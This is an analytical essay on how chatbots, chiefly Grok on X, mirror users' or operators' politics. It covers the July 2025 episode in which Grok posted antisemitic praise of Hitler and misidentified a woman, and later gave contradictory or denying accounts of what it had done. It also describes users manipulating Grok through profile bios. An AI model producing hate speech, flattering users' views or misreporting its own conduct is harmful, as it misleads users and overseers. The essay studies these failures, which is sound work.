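The November case therefore remains partly unexplained. Neither The Daily Dot nor Rude Vulture identifies an instruction to praise Musk, so Grok may have favoured him because of its training or because of an inference about its owner, and leading prompts may have exaggerated the result. xAI had added a line in July instructing Grok not to adopt Musk's beliefs, but this wouldn't necessarily have helped, because a model can follow that instruction and still overrate Musk's boxing ability.

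### Detecting a change in the instructions

Users noticed these changes because the answers were bizarre or the reasoning was visible. A subtler instruction might go unnoticed. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) tested a way to detect one without seeing the system prompt. An auditor asks a model a fixed set of general questions several times, then repeats them later. Software turns the answers into numbers, as in Bisbee and colleagues' study, and measures the cosine similarity between the two batches' averages. It then shuffles the answers to each question between the batches many times, recalculating the similarity each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give batches as dissimilar as the real ones, the auditor concludes that something has changed.

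In one experiment, the altered prompts said the model believed a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that Barack Obama planted a spy in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and told it to let this belief influence its answers without mentioning the theory. The questions were about politics in general and never about the theory. The test classified at least 98% of the prompt pairs correctly for each of three models. With Grok 4 and its real system prompt, the test detected all 37 alterations and flagged none of the 13 unaltered pairs.

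The test detects changes in answers, but not their direction or whom they benefit, so an innocent update could also trigger it. It also needs a baseline in which the model isn't already deferring to the operator. Grok 4 was already searching for Musk's opinions within days of its release, and an auditor who began measuring then would have recorded that as normal.

### Describing the user and assigning a role

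Operators often assign a role with the words "You are", while users describe themselves with "I am". This difference in wording should distinguish following an instruction from mirroring the user, and *GermanPartiesQA* tested whether it does. Batzner and colleagues took 418 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German website that matches voters with parties, and asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere to answer "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". An answer earned one point for matching a party's position, half a point if only one of the two was neutral, and nothing if they were opposed. The prompts then presented a leading politician as either the user ("I am") or the model's role ("You are").

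Batzner and colleagues expected a model to adapt partly to a user and completely to a role. The two prompts turned out to have almost the same effect. The 2024 version of *GermanPartiesQA* gives GPT-3.5's scores for agreement with the politician's own party:

| Politician's party | No politician | "I am" | "You are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 58.8 | 69.2 | 65.4 |
| Greens | 63.5 | 73.0 | 70.0 |
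| SPD | 61.6 | 66.3 | 66.7 |
| FDP | 53.3 | 62.0 | 61.0 |
| CDU/CSU | 54.7 | 63.4 | 67.8 |
| AfD | 43.3 | 54.6 | 55.9 |

Agreement rose by an average of 8.9 points across the six parties when the politician was the user and by 8.6 when the politician was the role. For some parties, the gap between the two was larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was about one point. For example, making the politician the role raised agreement more for the CDU/CSU and less for the Left.

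Batzner and colleagues argue from this similarity that "sycophancy" is the wrong word for what such tests measure, since it implies an intention to flatter, which no benchmark can detect. They prefer "persona-based steerability". Their caution about intentions is fair, but two prompts can produce the same shift for different reasons, and a shift toward the user's views is still mirroring in the sense used here, even without any intention to flatter. A better conclusion is that the prompt, like the "conservative Republican" sentence in Törnberg and Schimmel's audit, can be read as a request to answer on the person's behalf, in which case the model was asked to do the same thing in both conditions.

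The results also show that a persona controls a model only loosely. In the role of Alice Weidel, GPT-3.5 agreed less with the AfD than with its more moderate rivals, as it had when Weidel was the user. The most popular Weidel chatbot on Character.ai, a site for talking to imitations of public figures, had 152,400 interactions but matched the AfD's official positions only 58% of the time. Part of the reason may be that models lack accurate information about the parties. When the researchers asked models directly for the parties' positions, the answers were often wrong, especially for the SPD and the CDU/CSU. An operator who assigns a persona relies on how the model represents that person, so explicit instructions on a policy leave less to guesswork.

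The models shifted by very different amounts. With a CDU/CSU politician in the prompt, agreement with that party rose by more than 24% for GPT-4o, 12% for Cohere's Command R+ and only about 2% for Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude's small shift is partly due to the scoring, because it often answered "neutral", which earns half a point whenever the party takes a firm position. Without the half points, its agreement with the Left party in the ordinary test falls from 60.9 to 21.8, while GPT-4o's falls only from 71.7 to 56.3.

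### What operators may ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions and rules by authority. Since September 2025, the order from highest to lowest has been root, system, developer, user, guideline, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation. Developers, called operators here, outrank users, but either can change a user-level rule because it is only a default.

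Objectivity is one of those defaults. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Assume an objective point of view" at the user level in the February 2025 version, along with a rule against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. OpenAI's summary of its August 2026 update mentions no change to the ranking or to this default. So an operator may ask for one-sided answers, within limits. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* explains that the operator may not have the model feign neutrality while pushing an agenda. A party that campaigns for closed borders could offer a chatbot that openly argues its case, but not one that poses as an impartial adviser on immigration.

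OpenAI holds itself to a stricter standard than it holds its customers. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it pledges not to use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. An instruction like the one that hid sources about Musk would break that pledge.

Anthropic's rules are broadly similar. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) lets operators adjust Claude's default behaviour, restrict what it does and extend what users may ask for, within Anthropic's usage policies. Balanced treatment of contested political questions is a default, so a debating society could have Claude argue only one side. But operators may not turn Claude against its users. Whatever the system prompt says, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and it should not deceive them in ways that harm their interests. Anthropic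 can also issue more specific guidelines. These take priority over general helpfulness, but Anthropic writes that they should never conflict with the constitution.

Both companies thus accept a product with an open slant but consider it a wrong to the user to conceal one. Their policies are statements of intent, and OpenAI concedes in its *Model Spec* (2025) that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. The policies also mostly cover instructions. Nobody had instructed Grok 4 to consult Musk's views in July 2025, so a rule about what operators may request would not have stopped it from doing so.

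### When the operator orders mirroring

An operator can also tell a model to mirror its users' views. For example, a news app's system prompt might instruct the model to explain each story from the reader's political perspective, because readers who feel understood renew their subscriptions. A progressive reader would get a story about immigration with a stance score of −5, and a conservative reader would get one with a score of +5. If the operator deleted the instruction, both would get a story with a score of −1.

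A model may adopt a user's views because the operator has told it to, in which case its answers change with the user only while that instruction is in place. This still counts as mirroring, because the answers follow the user's politics and not those of the operator, who may have none. The operator causes the mirroring, much as raters can cause a habit of agreeing with users. If removing the instruction makes the answers the same for all users, the system prompt was responsible. If some differences remain, the model learned the habit in training, and rewriting the prompt will only partly correct it.

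Real cases are often less explicit. Some of the mirroring that Fu and colleagues measured may have been this kind of obedience, given the wording of their system prompt. ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025 and Grok's in July 2025 both contained some form of instruction to match the user's tone. Such an instruction concerns only tone, but a model may also match the user's views, since agreeing with an angry person is one way to sound like them.

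Whether the news app would be breaking the rules depends mostly on what it tells its readers. A developer can override OpenAI's objectivity default, but an app that presents the two versions as plain news comes close to feigning neutrality, even though it pushes no agenda of its own. OpenAI counts the behaviour as a fault in its own models. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* includes "user escalation", language that mirrors and amplifies the political stance in a prompt, among its categories of bias. It also counts one-sided coverage as bias when the user hasn't asked for it. The app's readers made no such request, although the operator made it on their behalf.

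## Mirroring in public threads and Grok's extremist replies of July 2025

In a private chat, a model has only one person's views to mirror, but a thread on X can contain posts by a progressive, a conservative and an extremist, and any of them can bring in Grok. X has included the chatbot since December 2024, according to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of non-consensual sexualised images requested from Grok. Grok's answers appear in the thread, where everyone can read them.

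### How software assembles a reply on X

A user, the asker, calls on Grok by writing a post that contains "@grok". Grok replies to that post, so the asker is the person talking to it. But the asker is usually reacting to something already in the thread, often a target post that they want Grok to judge or explain. For *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) collected 41,735 exchanges with Grok between August and November 2025. The asker tagged Grok in the thread's opening post in only about 6% of these exchanges.

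Software then assembles the model's input from the asker's post, other posts in the thread, and the system prompt, which includes instructions on how to read the posts. In its public account of the process, xAI doesn't say how many posts the software gathers, and it mentions that the bot has tools without naming them. *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025*, a copy of instructions that apparently belong to Grok's chat assistant and not to the X bot, lists tools that fetch a post with its "parents and replies", search X by meaning, and look up users. If the X bot has similar tools, its input can also include posts by people who never took part in the thread.

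Finally, the model generates a reply and the software posts it under the asker's post. In the period that Mei and colleagues studied, about 62% of tags received a reply, and half of the replies had 20 views or fewer after two days. The replies that caused an outcry in July 2025 were exceptions that spread through screenshots.

An asker can reveal very little in a thread. Some tags consist only of "@grok", which leaves the model with only other people's posts to work from. Grok's replies to earlier askers also stay in the thread. Suppose an extremist goads Grok into endorsing the claim that there is a plot to replace the native population, and a passer-by later asks whether immigration has risen. The model's input may include the extremist's questions and Grok's agreeable answers, so the passer-by could get a reply slanted by the extremist's views, in which case Grok would be echoing the thread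 rather than mirroring the asker.

### From the update to the apology

On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over the weekend, the company changed Grok's published system prompt. According to an NPR report, Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the new prompt instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated".

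A separate change followed on Monday 7 July, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time. According to a later xAI statement, which a private website reproduces under the title *groks instructies*, an update to the software that prepares the bot's input began adding a block of "deprecated" (retired) instructions.

The first reply to attract wide attention appeared on Tuesday morning. Someone had posted a screenshot of a woman on TikTok reacting to a sexist comment about women in the military, and another user asked Grok who she was. Mediaite's *Elon Musk's Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update* recounts that Grok gave a name, accused the woman of celebrating the deaths of white children in recent floods in Texas, and added a stock antisemitic insinuation about her surname. The identification was wrong. NPR found what seems to be the same video on TikTok from as early as 2021, and the X account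 that Grok tagged appears to have no connection to the woman.

Several users asked what the remark about the surname meant, and Grok explained the insinuation and defended it. Far-right accounts noticed these replies. Under a post by Andrew Torba, founder of the social network Gab, a user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok recommended Hitler. Elsewhere, neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into calling for a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape narratives. It also began calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character.

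xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. on Tuesday, 16 hours after the update, and deleted many of the posts. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission. On Wednesday, the day xAI released Grok 4, Musk offered a short explanation, which Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) quotes: "Grok was too compliant to user prompts." He added that it had been too eager to please. xAI's apology and full explanation came late on Friday night, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), by which time it was already Saturday 12 July on the American east coast.

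### The three lines that xAI blamed

xAI wrote that it had found the cause through "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system and check whether the problem disappears. The company hasn't published the results, so outsiders can judge its conclusions only by how well they fit the replies. It blamed three lines.

One line began "You tell it like it is" and added that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The wording has a political slant, because "politically correct" is mostly a label that the right uses for the left. But the line applied to every asker, so any slant it produced in the replies would come from the operator and not from the asker.

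Another line read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post", followed by "Reflect that in your response". Tone and language concern only register, but context is much broader. If everyone in a thread assumes a conspiracy is real, that assumption is part of the context, and a reply that reflects it will assume the same. Of the three lines, this one most directly encourages mirroring. It is also ambiguous, since "the post" could mean the asker's message or the target post.

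The remaining line told Grok to "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and not to repeat information from the original post. People who reply in a political thread usually take a side. A neutral summary, the safest kind of answer, is rarely engaging and mostly repeats what is already there, so this line discourages it.

According to xAI, the three lines together made Grok set aside its core values to be engaging and "reinforce any previously user-triggered leanings" in a thread, including hate speech. The company singled out the line about tone and context, saying it had led Grok to put consistency with earlier posts ahead of responding responsibly. OpenAI had ruled out a similar line about matching the user's "vibe" as the cause of GPT-4o's flattery three months earlier. Both findings can be right, because Grok's line covered context as well as tone and applied to threads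 full of strangers' posts.

The retired block contained other instructions that xAI did not blame. It described Grok as "maximally based", internet slang for someone who states unpopular opinions without apology, and as "extremely skeptical" of mainstream authority. It also required Grok to mention any related "news, backstory, or world event". That requirement would explain why Grok supplied a story about the Texas floods when the asker wanted only the name of the woman in the screenshot. Another instruction, not to provide links, would have made the story harder to check.

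### How far mirroring explains the replies

If Grok was mirroring its users, extremists should have received extremist replies while other people received ordinary ones. Some of the best-known replies fit this pattern. Gizmodo describes a far-right user who asked for other occasions when "it was them", meaning Jews, and Grok listed Jewish academics. Other replies don't fit, such as one in which Grok defiantly accepted the name "GroKKK" from a user who was comparing it to the Ku Klux Klan.

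| What the asker wrote | What Grok did | Fits mirroring of the asker? |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral question about who a woman was | Added an antisemitic insinuation | No |
| Questions about what the insinuation meant | Explained and defended it | Unclear |
| A leading question under a far-right figure's post | Recommended Hitler | Yes |
| A far-right user's request for more examples | Supplied them | Yes |
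| A comparison with the Ku Klux Klan | Embraced it | Probably not |

The replies that fit mirroring are weaker evidence for it than they seem. A question about who could best "deal with this problem" presupposes that Jews are a problem, and Grok might have accepted that premise no matter who asked. The comparison with the Klan is also ambiguous, because a sympathiser could have meant it as praise.

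The question about the woman in the screenshot is the most informative case because it gave no hint of the asker's politics for Grok to mirror. The target post wasn't an obvious source of the antisemitism either. The comment in the screenshot was hostile to women, which could have encouraged a hostile tone, but Mediaite's account of the post includes nothing about Jews or floods. The antisemitism came either from outside the visible exchange or from Grok's training.

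One likely source of the extremist replies is other people's posts. CBS News reports that several users noticed Grok apparently drawing on far-right troll accounts for its claims about the woman. If so, Grok found the trolls' version of events while looking for her name and repeated their views to someone who had expressed none. This is consistent with xAI's description of the bot as "susceptible to existing X user posts", which includes posts by people other than the asker. Musk's explanation was narrower, but a bot that was merely "too compliant to user prompts" would have answered the question about the woman with a name or admitted that it didn't know.

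There are probably more replies of this kind, but they are hard to identify from press reports. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* reports that Grok brought up the same account "unprompted" in other posts, and cites the reply that praised Hitler as an example. But that reply answered the leading question under Torba's post. The asker may not have mentioned the account, but did ask who should deal with the supposed problem.

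Grok's first public replies could also have influenced its later ones. CBS News found that Grok acknowledged its mistake about the woman's identity several times and then continued making antisemitic comments about her, sometimes in the same conversation. If Grok had only been agreeing with its critics, it should have stuck with the correction. It may also have been continuing the text of the thread, which already contained its own antisemitic replies.

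Grok's explanations don't help decide between these possibilities, because they contradict each other. Its replies variously described the posts as satire, a sarcastic jab at a troll and an error by an earlier version of Grok. The Intercept (2025) reports that Grok's replies over the following days denied that the incident had happened. After xAI published its statement, Grok wrote to a user that old code had made it "an unwitting echo for extremist posts", but this repeats the company's explanation and doesn't independently confirm it.

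Grok's replies are usually compared to those of Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, users had baited Tay into racist and antisemitic statements, including praise of Hitler, and Microsoft took it down. Users also baited Grok into many of its posts, but the post that triggered the others was a reply to a question that wasn't bait.

### The other change to the prompt

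The published line about politically incorrect claims could explain Grok's replies without mirroring, and NPR's report links Grok's behaviour to that line. xAI removed the line on the same Tuesday that it switched off the bot, so the end of the incident doesn't show whether the line or mirroring caused the replies.

The published line was probably not enough to cause the extremist replies by itself, although it may have made them worse. It was in place by Monday at the latest, when the complaints concerned ordinary partisanship. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, describes a reply that called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. The reported praise of Hitler came after the since-retired instructions went live. xAI also soon restored a version of the published line. The new wording, quoted in The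 Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, required "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". When Mei and colleagues began collecting replies a month later, they found users who complained that Grok would not entertain antisemitic views.

The New York Times put political questions to Grok before and after xAI's changes, The Decoder reports. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, while its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. Because the newspaper was the asker each time, the shift came from xAI's changes and not from the asker's views. During the 16 hours, then, xAI had already moved Grok's political baseline to the right, and the instructions it later retired made individual replies more easily influenced by whatever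 was in the thread.

xAI's account has gaps. After the "white genocide" incident in May, the company began publishing Grok's system prompts so that people could see what it was asking of Grok. But the published history leaves out the instructions that xAI now considered decisive, including the line about offending people, which Willison noticed was missing. Nobody outside xAI can tell when those instructions were last in use, or whether Grok behaved better under them then. xAI also wrote that it tests the X bot against a range of user types before releasing changes, but either nobody ran those tests on this update or they missed the problem.

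The company's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" is also only partly right. The faulty code was separate from the model, but none of the three lines mentions Jews, and the same instructions could have made a model rude about a different group. The antisemitic material had to come from Grok's training or from posts on X, and the instructions only made Grok more likely to use it. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised, since companies initially train these models on unfiltered text from the internet.

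### Tone and belief in a large sample of replies

Press reports collect the worst replies. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader sample of 182,707 threads, with about 1.1 million posts, from March to early October 2025. The researchers ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, a program that scores text for obscenity, threats, insults and other kinds of abuse. It flagged 366 replies, or 0.09%, and three annotators then read all of these along with the posts that had led to them.

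Two patterns stood out. In persona adoption, a user instructs Grok to play a character. One user asked Grok to translate an Indian politician's condolences for flood victims in Nepal into English, with curse words, in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, and it did. In tone mirroring, Grok copies the user's way of speaking without being told to. Another user asked why a dead animal's feet were twitching in boiling water, then swore at Grok. Grok's reply was also full of profanity, but it gave an ordinary scientific explanation involving heat and muscle proteins.

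In both examples, Grok copied the user's register but not their beliefs, so neither counts as mirroring. The first reply still offered condolences, and a polite user would presumably have got the same account of the muscle proteins. One user in the sample with visibly antisemitic views asked how a cartoon heroine would handle "jewish subversion" in her kingdom. Grok played along with the cartoon but rejected the conspiracy theory.

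Two other threads come closer to showing Grok copying a user's beliefs. In one, a user complained that X censors small accounts, and Grok sympathised in three successive replies. In the last, it cited a study in support of the complaint, but also concluded that the system was "not a conspiracy". In the other thread, two people argued over whether the Quran or Hindu scripture was more scientific, and Grok's replies to the Quran's defender favoured the Quran. In both cases, though, Grok may have been giving its usual view.

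*@GROKSET* is poor evidence about the July incident, even though its dates cover it. The clearest sign is a zero. Detoxify flagged no identity attacks, its category for abuse aimed at groups such as Jews, in a seven-month period that included Grok's praise of Hitler. Several features of the study could have produced this result:

- xAI deleted many of the worst posts, and Migliarini and colleagues warn that such posts may have disappeared before they could collect them. They describe their 0.09% as a lower bound for this reason.
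- They halved their sampling in July, from about 300 conversations in every six hours to about 150, while they tested changes to their software. At that rate, the 16 hours would have contributed about 400 conversations. Mei and colleagues counted an average of about 13,000 Grok replies an hour later in the year. If July was similar, Grok posted roughly 200,000 replies in those 16 hours, and the sample would have caught very few of them.
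- Detoxify mostly flagged obscene or insulting language. An insinuation about a surname contains no swear words, so it may not have reached the threshold.

The study is better evidence about ordinary days. On those, foul language in Grok's replies was rare and usually followed a user's lead.

### Grok's public replies since July 2025

xAI deleted the retired instructions, rebuilt the software that had added them and simulated the threads that had set off the extremist replies to check that they no longer did. It added monitoring and new checks before release. It had already announced on 8 July that it would block hate speech before Grok posts it. The revised system prompt also addressed leading questions. If a user demanded a partisan answer to a subjective political question, Grok could ignore the demand and give a non-partisan one.

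Within days, Grok 4 had a related problem: it gave its surname as Hitler. xAI responded by instructing the model that, for questions about its identity, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" (quoted by Willison). The wording suggests that Grok had searched for itself and found the coverage of MechaHitler. The July posts had become source material for later answers, which did not depend on the asker's opinion.

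By the autumn, Grok was disagreeing with many of the people who tagged it. Two researchers on Mei's team closely examined 1,002 exchanges, and the team "observed little sycophantic behavior". Grok often stood by its answers when users objected, and changed them when it found that it had relied on a biased source or made another mistake. In about 13.5% of the full sample, a user debated with Grok. These results are encouraging, but the researchers were looking for agreement with users who were wrong. They didn't compare the answers Grok gave people with different politics, so they could have missed mirroring on questions without a correct answer.

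Users could still steer Grok into offensive posts in 2026. The most serious problem that year was that Grok produced sexualised images of real people on request. This was compliance rather than mirroring, since it didn't depend on anyone's opinions. In November, Landymore (2026) reported in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* that Grok had criticised its owner in a public reply. The reply shows that Grok doesn't always defer to Musk, but it is weak evidence about mirroring, because a critic of Musk who tags Grok may be getting the answer they hoped for.

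A more relevant episode came in August 2026, when, according to IBTimes UK (2026), users made Grok post offensive messages about Musk by exploiting the bios on their profiles. This was a trick rather than mirroring, but it implies that the text of a bio could reach the model along with the thread. Many people on X state their politics in their bio. If the software routinely supplies bios, two askers who post the same neutral question under the same post may send Grok different political labels, much like the voter profiles that Fu and colleagues placed in their system prompts. Mei and colleagues found that askers' bios were related to the role Grok took in their exchanges, such as settling a dispute or arguing against the asker. Much of that relationship presumably reflects differences in what people ask for. Isolating any effect of the bio would require sending the same post from accounts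 that differ only in their bios.

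## Whom a model follows when several people disagree

In private chats, a model can tell both parties to a quarrel that they are right, because neither sees the other's answer. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models do this. It used 1,591 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that none of these storytellers were. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's point of view. Eleven models then read the two versions separately and had to judge each narrator either in the wrong or not in the wrong.

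On average, the models cleared both storytellers in 48% of the pairs. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 15%, GPT-5 in 22% and Llama 3 8B in 68%. Cheng and colleagues used pairs because a model that clears someone Reddit users condemned may have different values from theirs. But a model with consistent values should favour the same side of a conflict, whoever describes it.

Some of the 48% probably has causes other than deference to the speaker. A model that finds neither person at fault will also clear both, since the forced choice left no other way to express that. The two versions also differ in more than who is speaking. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went to a sports bar without making dinner. In the rewritten version, the mother asks about "a much-needed night" out with her coworkers. Her version gives her a better excuse, and a model could clear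 her for that reason.

Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the stories in the third person, so that nobody in them was speaking to the model. This hardly changed the results. GPT-4o's rate fell from 40% to 35% and Llama 3 8B's from 68% to 64%, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 67% to 68%. The models therefore seem to have sided largely with whoever's version of events they read, rather than mainly with the person talking to them, although some models in the study still answered a third-person story with "you".

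*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) puts both sides of a dispute into one prompt and changes only which side belongs to the user and which side comes first. With 60 disputes, this makes 240 prompts. Suppose a model sides with a landlord 70% of the time when the user is the landlord and 40% of the time when the user is the tenant. The arguments are identical, so the 30-point gap is due to whose side the user is on.

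### The same test on consumer websites

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the two-sided test in spring 2026 with 1,000 pairs and four newer models. They sent the stories both through each company's API, which programmers use, and through its public website. The table gives the share of pairs in which the model cleared both people.

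| Model | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models sided with both people about twice as often on the website as through the API, and DeepSeek did so about half as often. Klem and Peters ran the website test three times, and the differences persisted. They don't know the cause, but companies often give their websites system prompts and other features that API users don't get. The test covered family quarrels, not politics, but the results are still a good reason not to assume that Grok's bot on X treats people the way Grok does through the API.

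### Why a shared thread is different

If the mother and the teenager argue in the same public thread and one of them tags a model, both can read its reply, so the model can't tell each of them separately that the other was wrong. If it sides with the mother in one reply and the teenager in the next, everyone can see the contradiction, and the earlier reply may be part of the input for the later one.

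The model can still say that both have a point. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) suggests that models tend to do something similar even with one person. Models that judged a user's action wrong in an independent evaluation often left that judgement out of their reply to the user. When they disagreed with a user's opinion, they tended to grant it some merit. In a thread, the same habit could produce a vague compromise that offends nobody, or spare only the asker from criticism, since the reply addresses them and only mentions the other person.

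When several people take part in a conversation, it is unclear what following "the user's view" would mean. Suppose a conservative posts on X that immigration has pushed up rents in her town. Three progressives reply that greedy landlords are to blame. An extremist then posts five times that a hidden elite is importing foreigners to replace the locals. A student writes that the real cause must be planning rules, and asks Grok whether the original post is true. A few hundred people read the thread without posting.

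| Whom the model follows | What it blames for the rents |
|---|---|
| The asker | Planning rules |
| The author of the target post | Immigration |
| The largest group of participants | Landlords |
| The loudest speaker, who was also the last before the question | A plot |
| The silent audience | Whatever the model infers that readers believe |

The student is the one talking to the model, so only the answer about planning rules would be mirroring in the sense used so far. The other answers would also follow somebody's opinion instead of the evidence, but they would look different in a test that varied only the asker's politics. "The largest group" is also ambiguous, because there are more progressives than anyone else, but the extremist wrote half of the ten posts. A model that responds to the amount of text on each side could therefore treat one person as the majority.

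### Several people in one user's turn

Developers train most chat models on conversations with one user. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that software for groups typically works around this by putting everyone's messages into a single user turn, with a name before each message. If Grok's input on X has this layout, all four opinions about the rents appear where a model has learned to find its user's opinion.

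Yang and colleagues describe what a model serving several people should do with a formula. The model should choose the action that maximises

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where U is how well the action serves a particular person and w is how much priority that person has. The action must also respect any rules about rank and privacy. To ask whom a model follows is to ask which weights its answers imply. A company can set the weights, for example by ranking a director above an intern. Nobody sets them for a public thread. Yang and colleagues argue that without a rule for settling conflicts, models may favour assertive wording or the roles that speak most often. The extremist in the rent thread would benefit from both.

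In one experiment, 26 models received conflicting requests from simulated colleagues with different levels of authority. For example, a chief executive might want to halt work on a product and announce this to the company, while an engineer wants to continue and post updates on a personal blog. Each model had to list which requests it would accept and which it would refuse. Models did substantially worse when the requests conflicted. This shows that they have trouble ranking several people's wishes even when the rules give a correct order, but it doesn't show whom they would favour in a thread where everyone has the same rank.

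A related benchmark covers agents that represent one party while talking to another, such as a vendor in a negotiation. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) found that some models resisted the other party's attempts to turn them against their own side while still carrying out that side's legitimate requests, whereas others too often refused both. Loyalty to one side is right for such an agent. Someone who asks a model about a post on X may also expect loyalty, but whoever wrote the post has good reason to want a fair judge.

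### Who tags Grok, and what they want

People often use Grok in disputes with several participants. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 pairs of requests and replies from March to May 2025. About 80% of the requests were replies in existing threads. The typical request came about five hours after the thread began, so other people had time to join. Politics was the most common topic, at 38%.

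Bobek and colleagues used a language model to sort the requests by purpose. It classified 36.6% as requests for information, 17.8% as requests to verify something and 12.5% as debate, which includes questions such as "Who is right?" In a later sample, Mei and colleagues classified 51% as information seeking, 21.7% as fact-checking and 12.8% as opinions and advice. They also found that fact-checking was more common deep in a thread, where more people have usually posted.

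The roles that Mei and colleagues identified show that users want different things from Grok. It acts as a "truth arbiter" when it decides a question that several users dispute, and as an "advocate" when it supplies one side with arguments. A one-sided answer is weak evidence of mirroring if the user openly asked for an advocate, but it is a fault if the user wanted an arbiter. Unlike Grok, private chatbots rarely have to settle an argument between people who are both present.

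Bobek and colleagues report that 76.8% of users tagged Grok only once, and conclude that adoption is widespread but shallow. Their sampling exaggerates the share of one-time users. Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million requests in a single week of August 2025, so a sample of 169,137 from almost three months probably missed most of what frequent users wrote. Someone who tagged Grok ten times could easily appear in the sample only once.

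The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or further replies, so a reply usually has few silent readers, and the person who asked may be the main reader. But a model can't adjust to the size of its audience, because the audience forms only after the model has replied.

### Whether Grok's verdicts follow the author or the crowd

Researchers can use fact-check requests to compare Grok's verdicts with the politics of the people involved. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied such requests to Grok and to Perplexity, a rival company's bot on X, between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report that the latest version of Renault, Mosleh and Rand's paper counts 1,555,275 requests in English.

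People who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Members of both parties mostly asked about posts by Republicans. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. Earlier research with professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters found the same pattern.

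This counts against two simple explanations of Grok's behaviour. If Grok agreed with whoever wrote the target post, it would rate most posts as accurate, and Republican authors would do as well as Democratic ones. If it sided with the political majority among its askers, Republican authors should do better. But the result doesn't show that Grok ignores the politics of the individual asker. The following invented figures give the share of posts that a bot rates inaccurate, with Republicans making 60% of the requests:

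| Author of the post | Republican asks | Democrat asks | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 50% | 70% | 58% |
| Democrat | 45% | 25% | 37% |

This bot strongly mirrors its askers. Its verdict shifts by 20 points in favour of the asker's side, whether the post comes from a Republican or a Democrat. The bot still rates Republicans' posts inaccurate more often overall, as Grok does, because its usual verdict on them is harsher.

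Renault and colleagues' summary of their results covers the politics of the askers and of the people who wrote the posts, but it doesn't compare the verdicts that Republican and Democratic askers received. Even that comparison could mislead, because a Republican may ask about a Democrat's post only when it looks especially doubtful. A better comparison would use the verdicts that askers from each party received on the same post.

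A comparison with Perplexity provides some indirect evidence. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and one called the post true while the other called it false 13.6% of the time. If each bot simply followed its own users, who lean in opposite political directions, such contradictions should have been more common. But a bot could lean slightly toward its users without often reversing a verdict, and the people who asked the two bots about a given post may not have disagreed.

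### Whether Grok follows the asker's doubts

Wack and Warren studied 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". People usually ask this when they doubt a post. A model would mostly answer "false" if it followed their doubts and "true" if it followed the post's author. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 posts and judged 51.4% of them to be true.

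Either habit alone would probably have produced a less even split, though the two could cancel out. The split also seems to reflect the posts themselves. Wack and Warren had Perplexity's search model judge a sample of the same posts. When it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Most verdicts can therefore be explained without considering who was asking, although the asker could have influenced some of the fifth of "false" verdicts on which the models disagreed. The two models may also share some errors.

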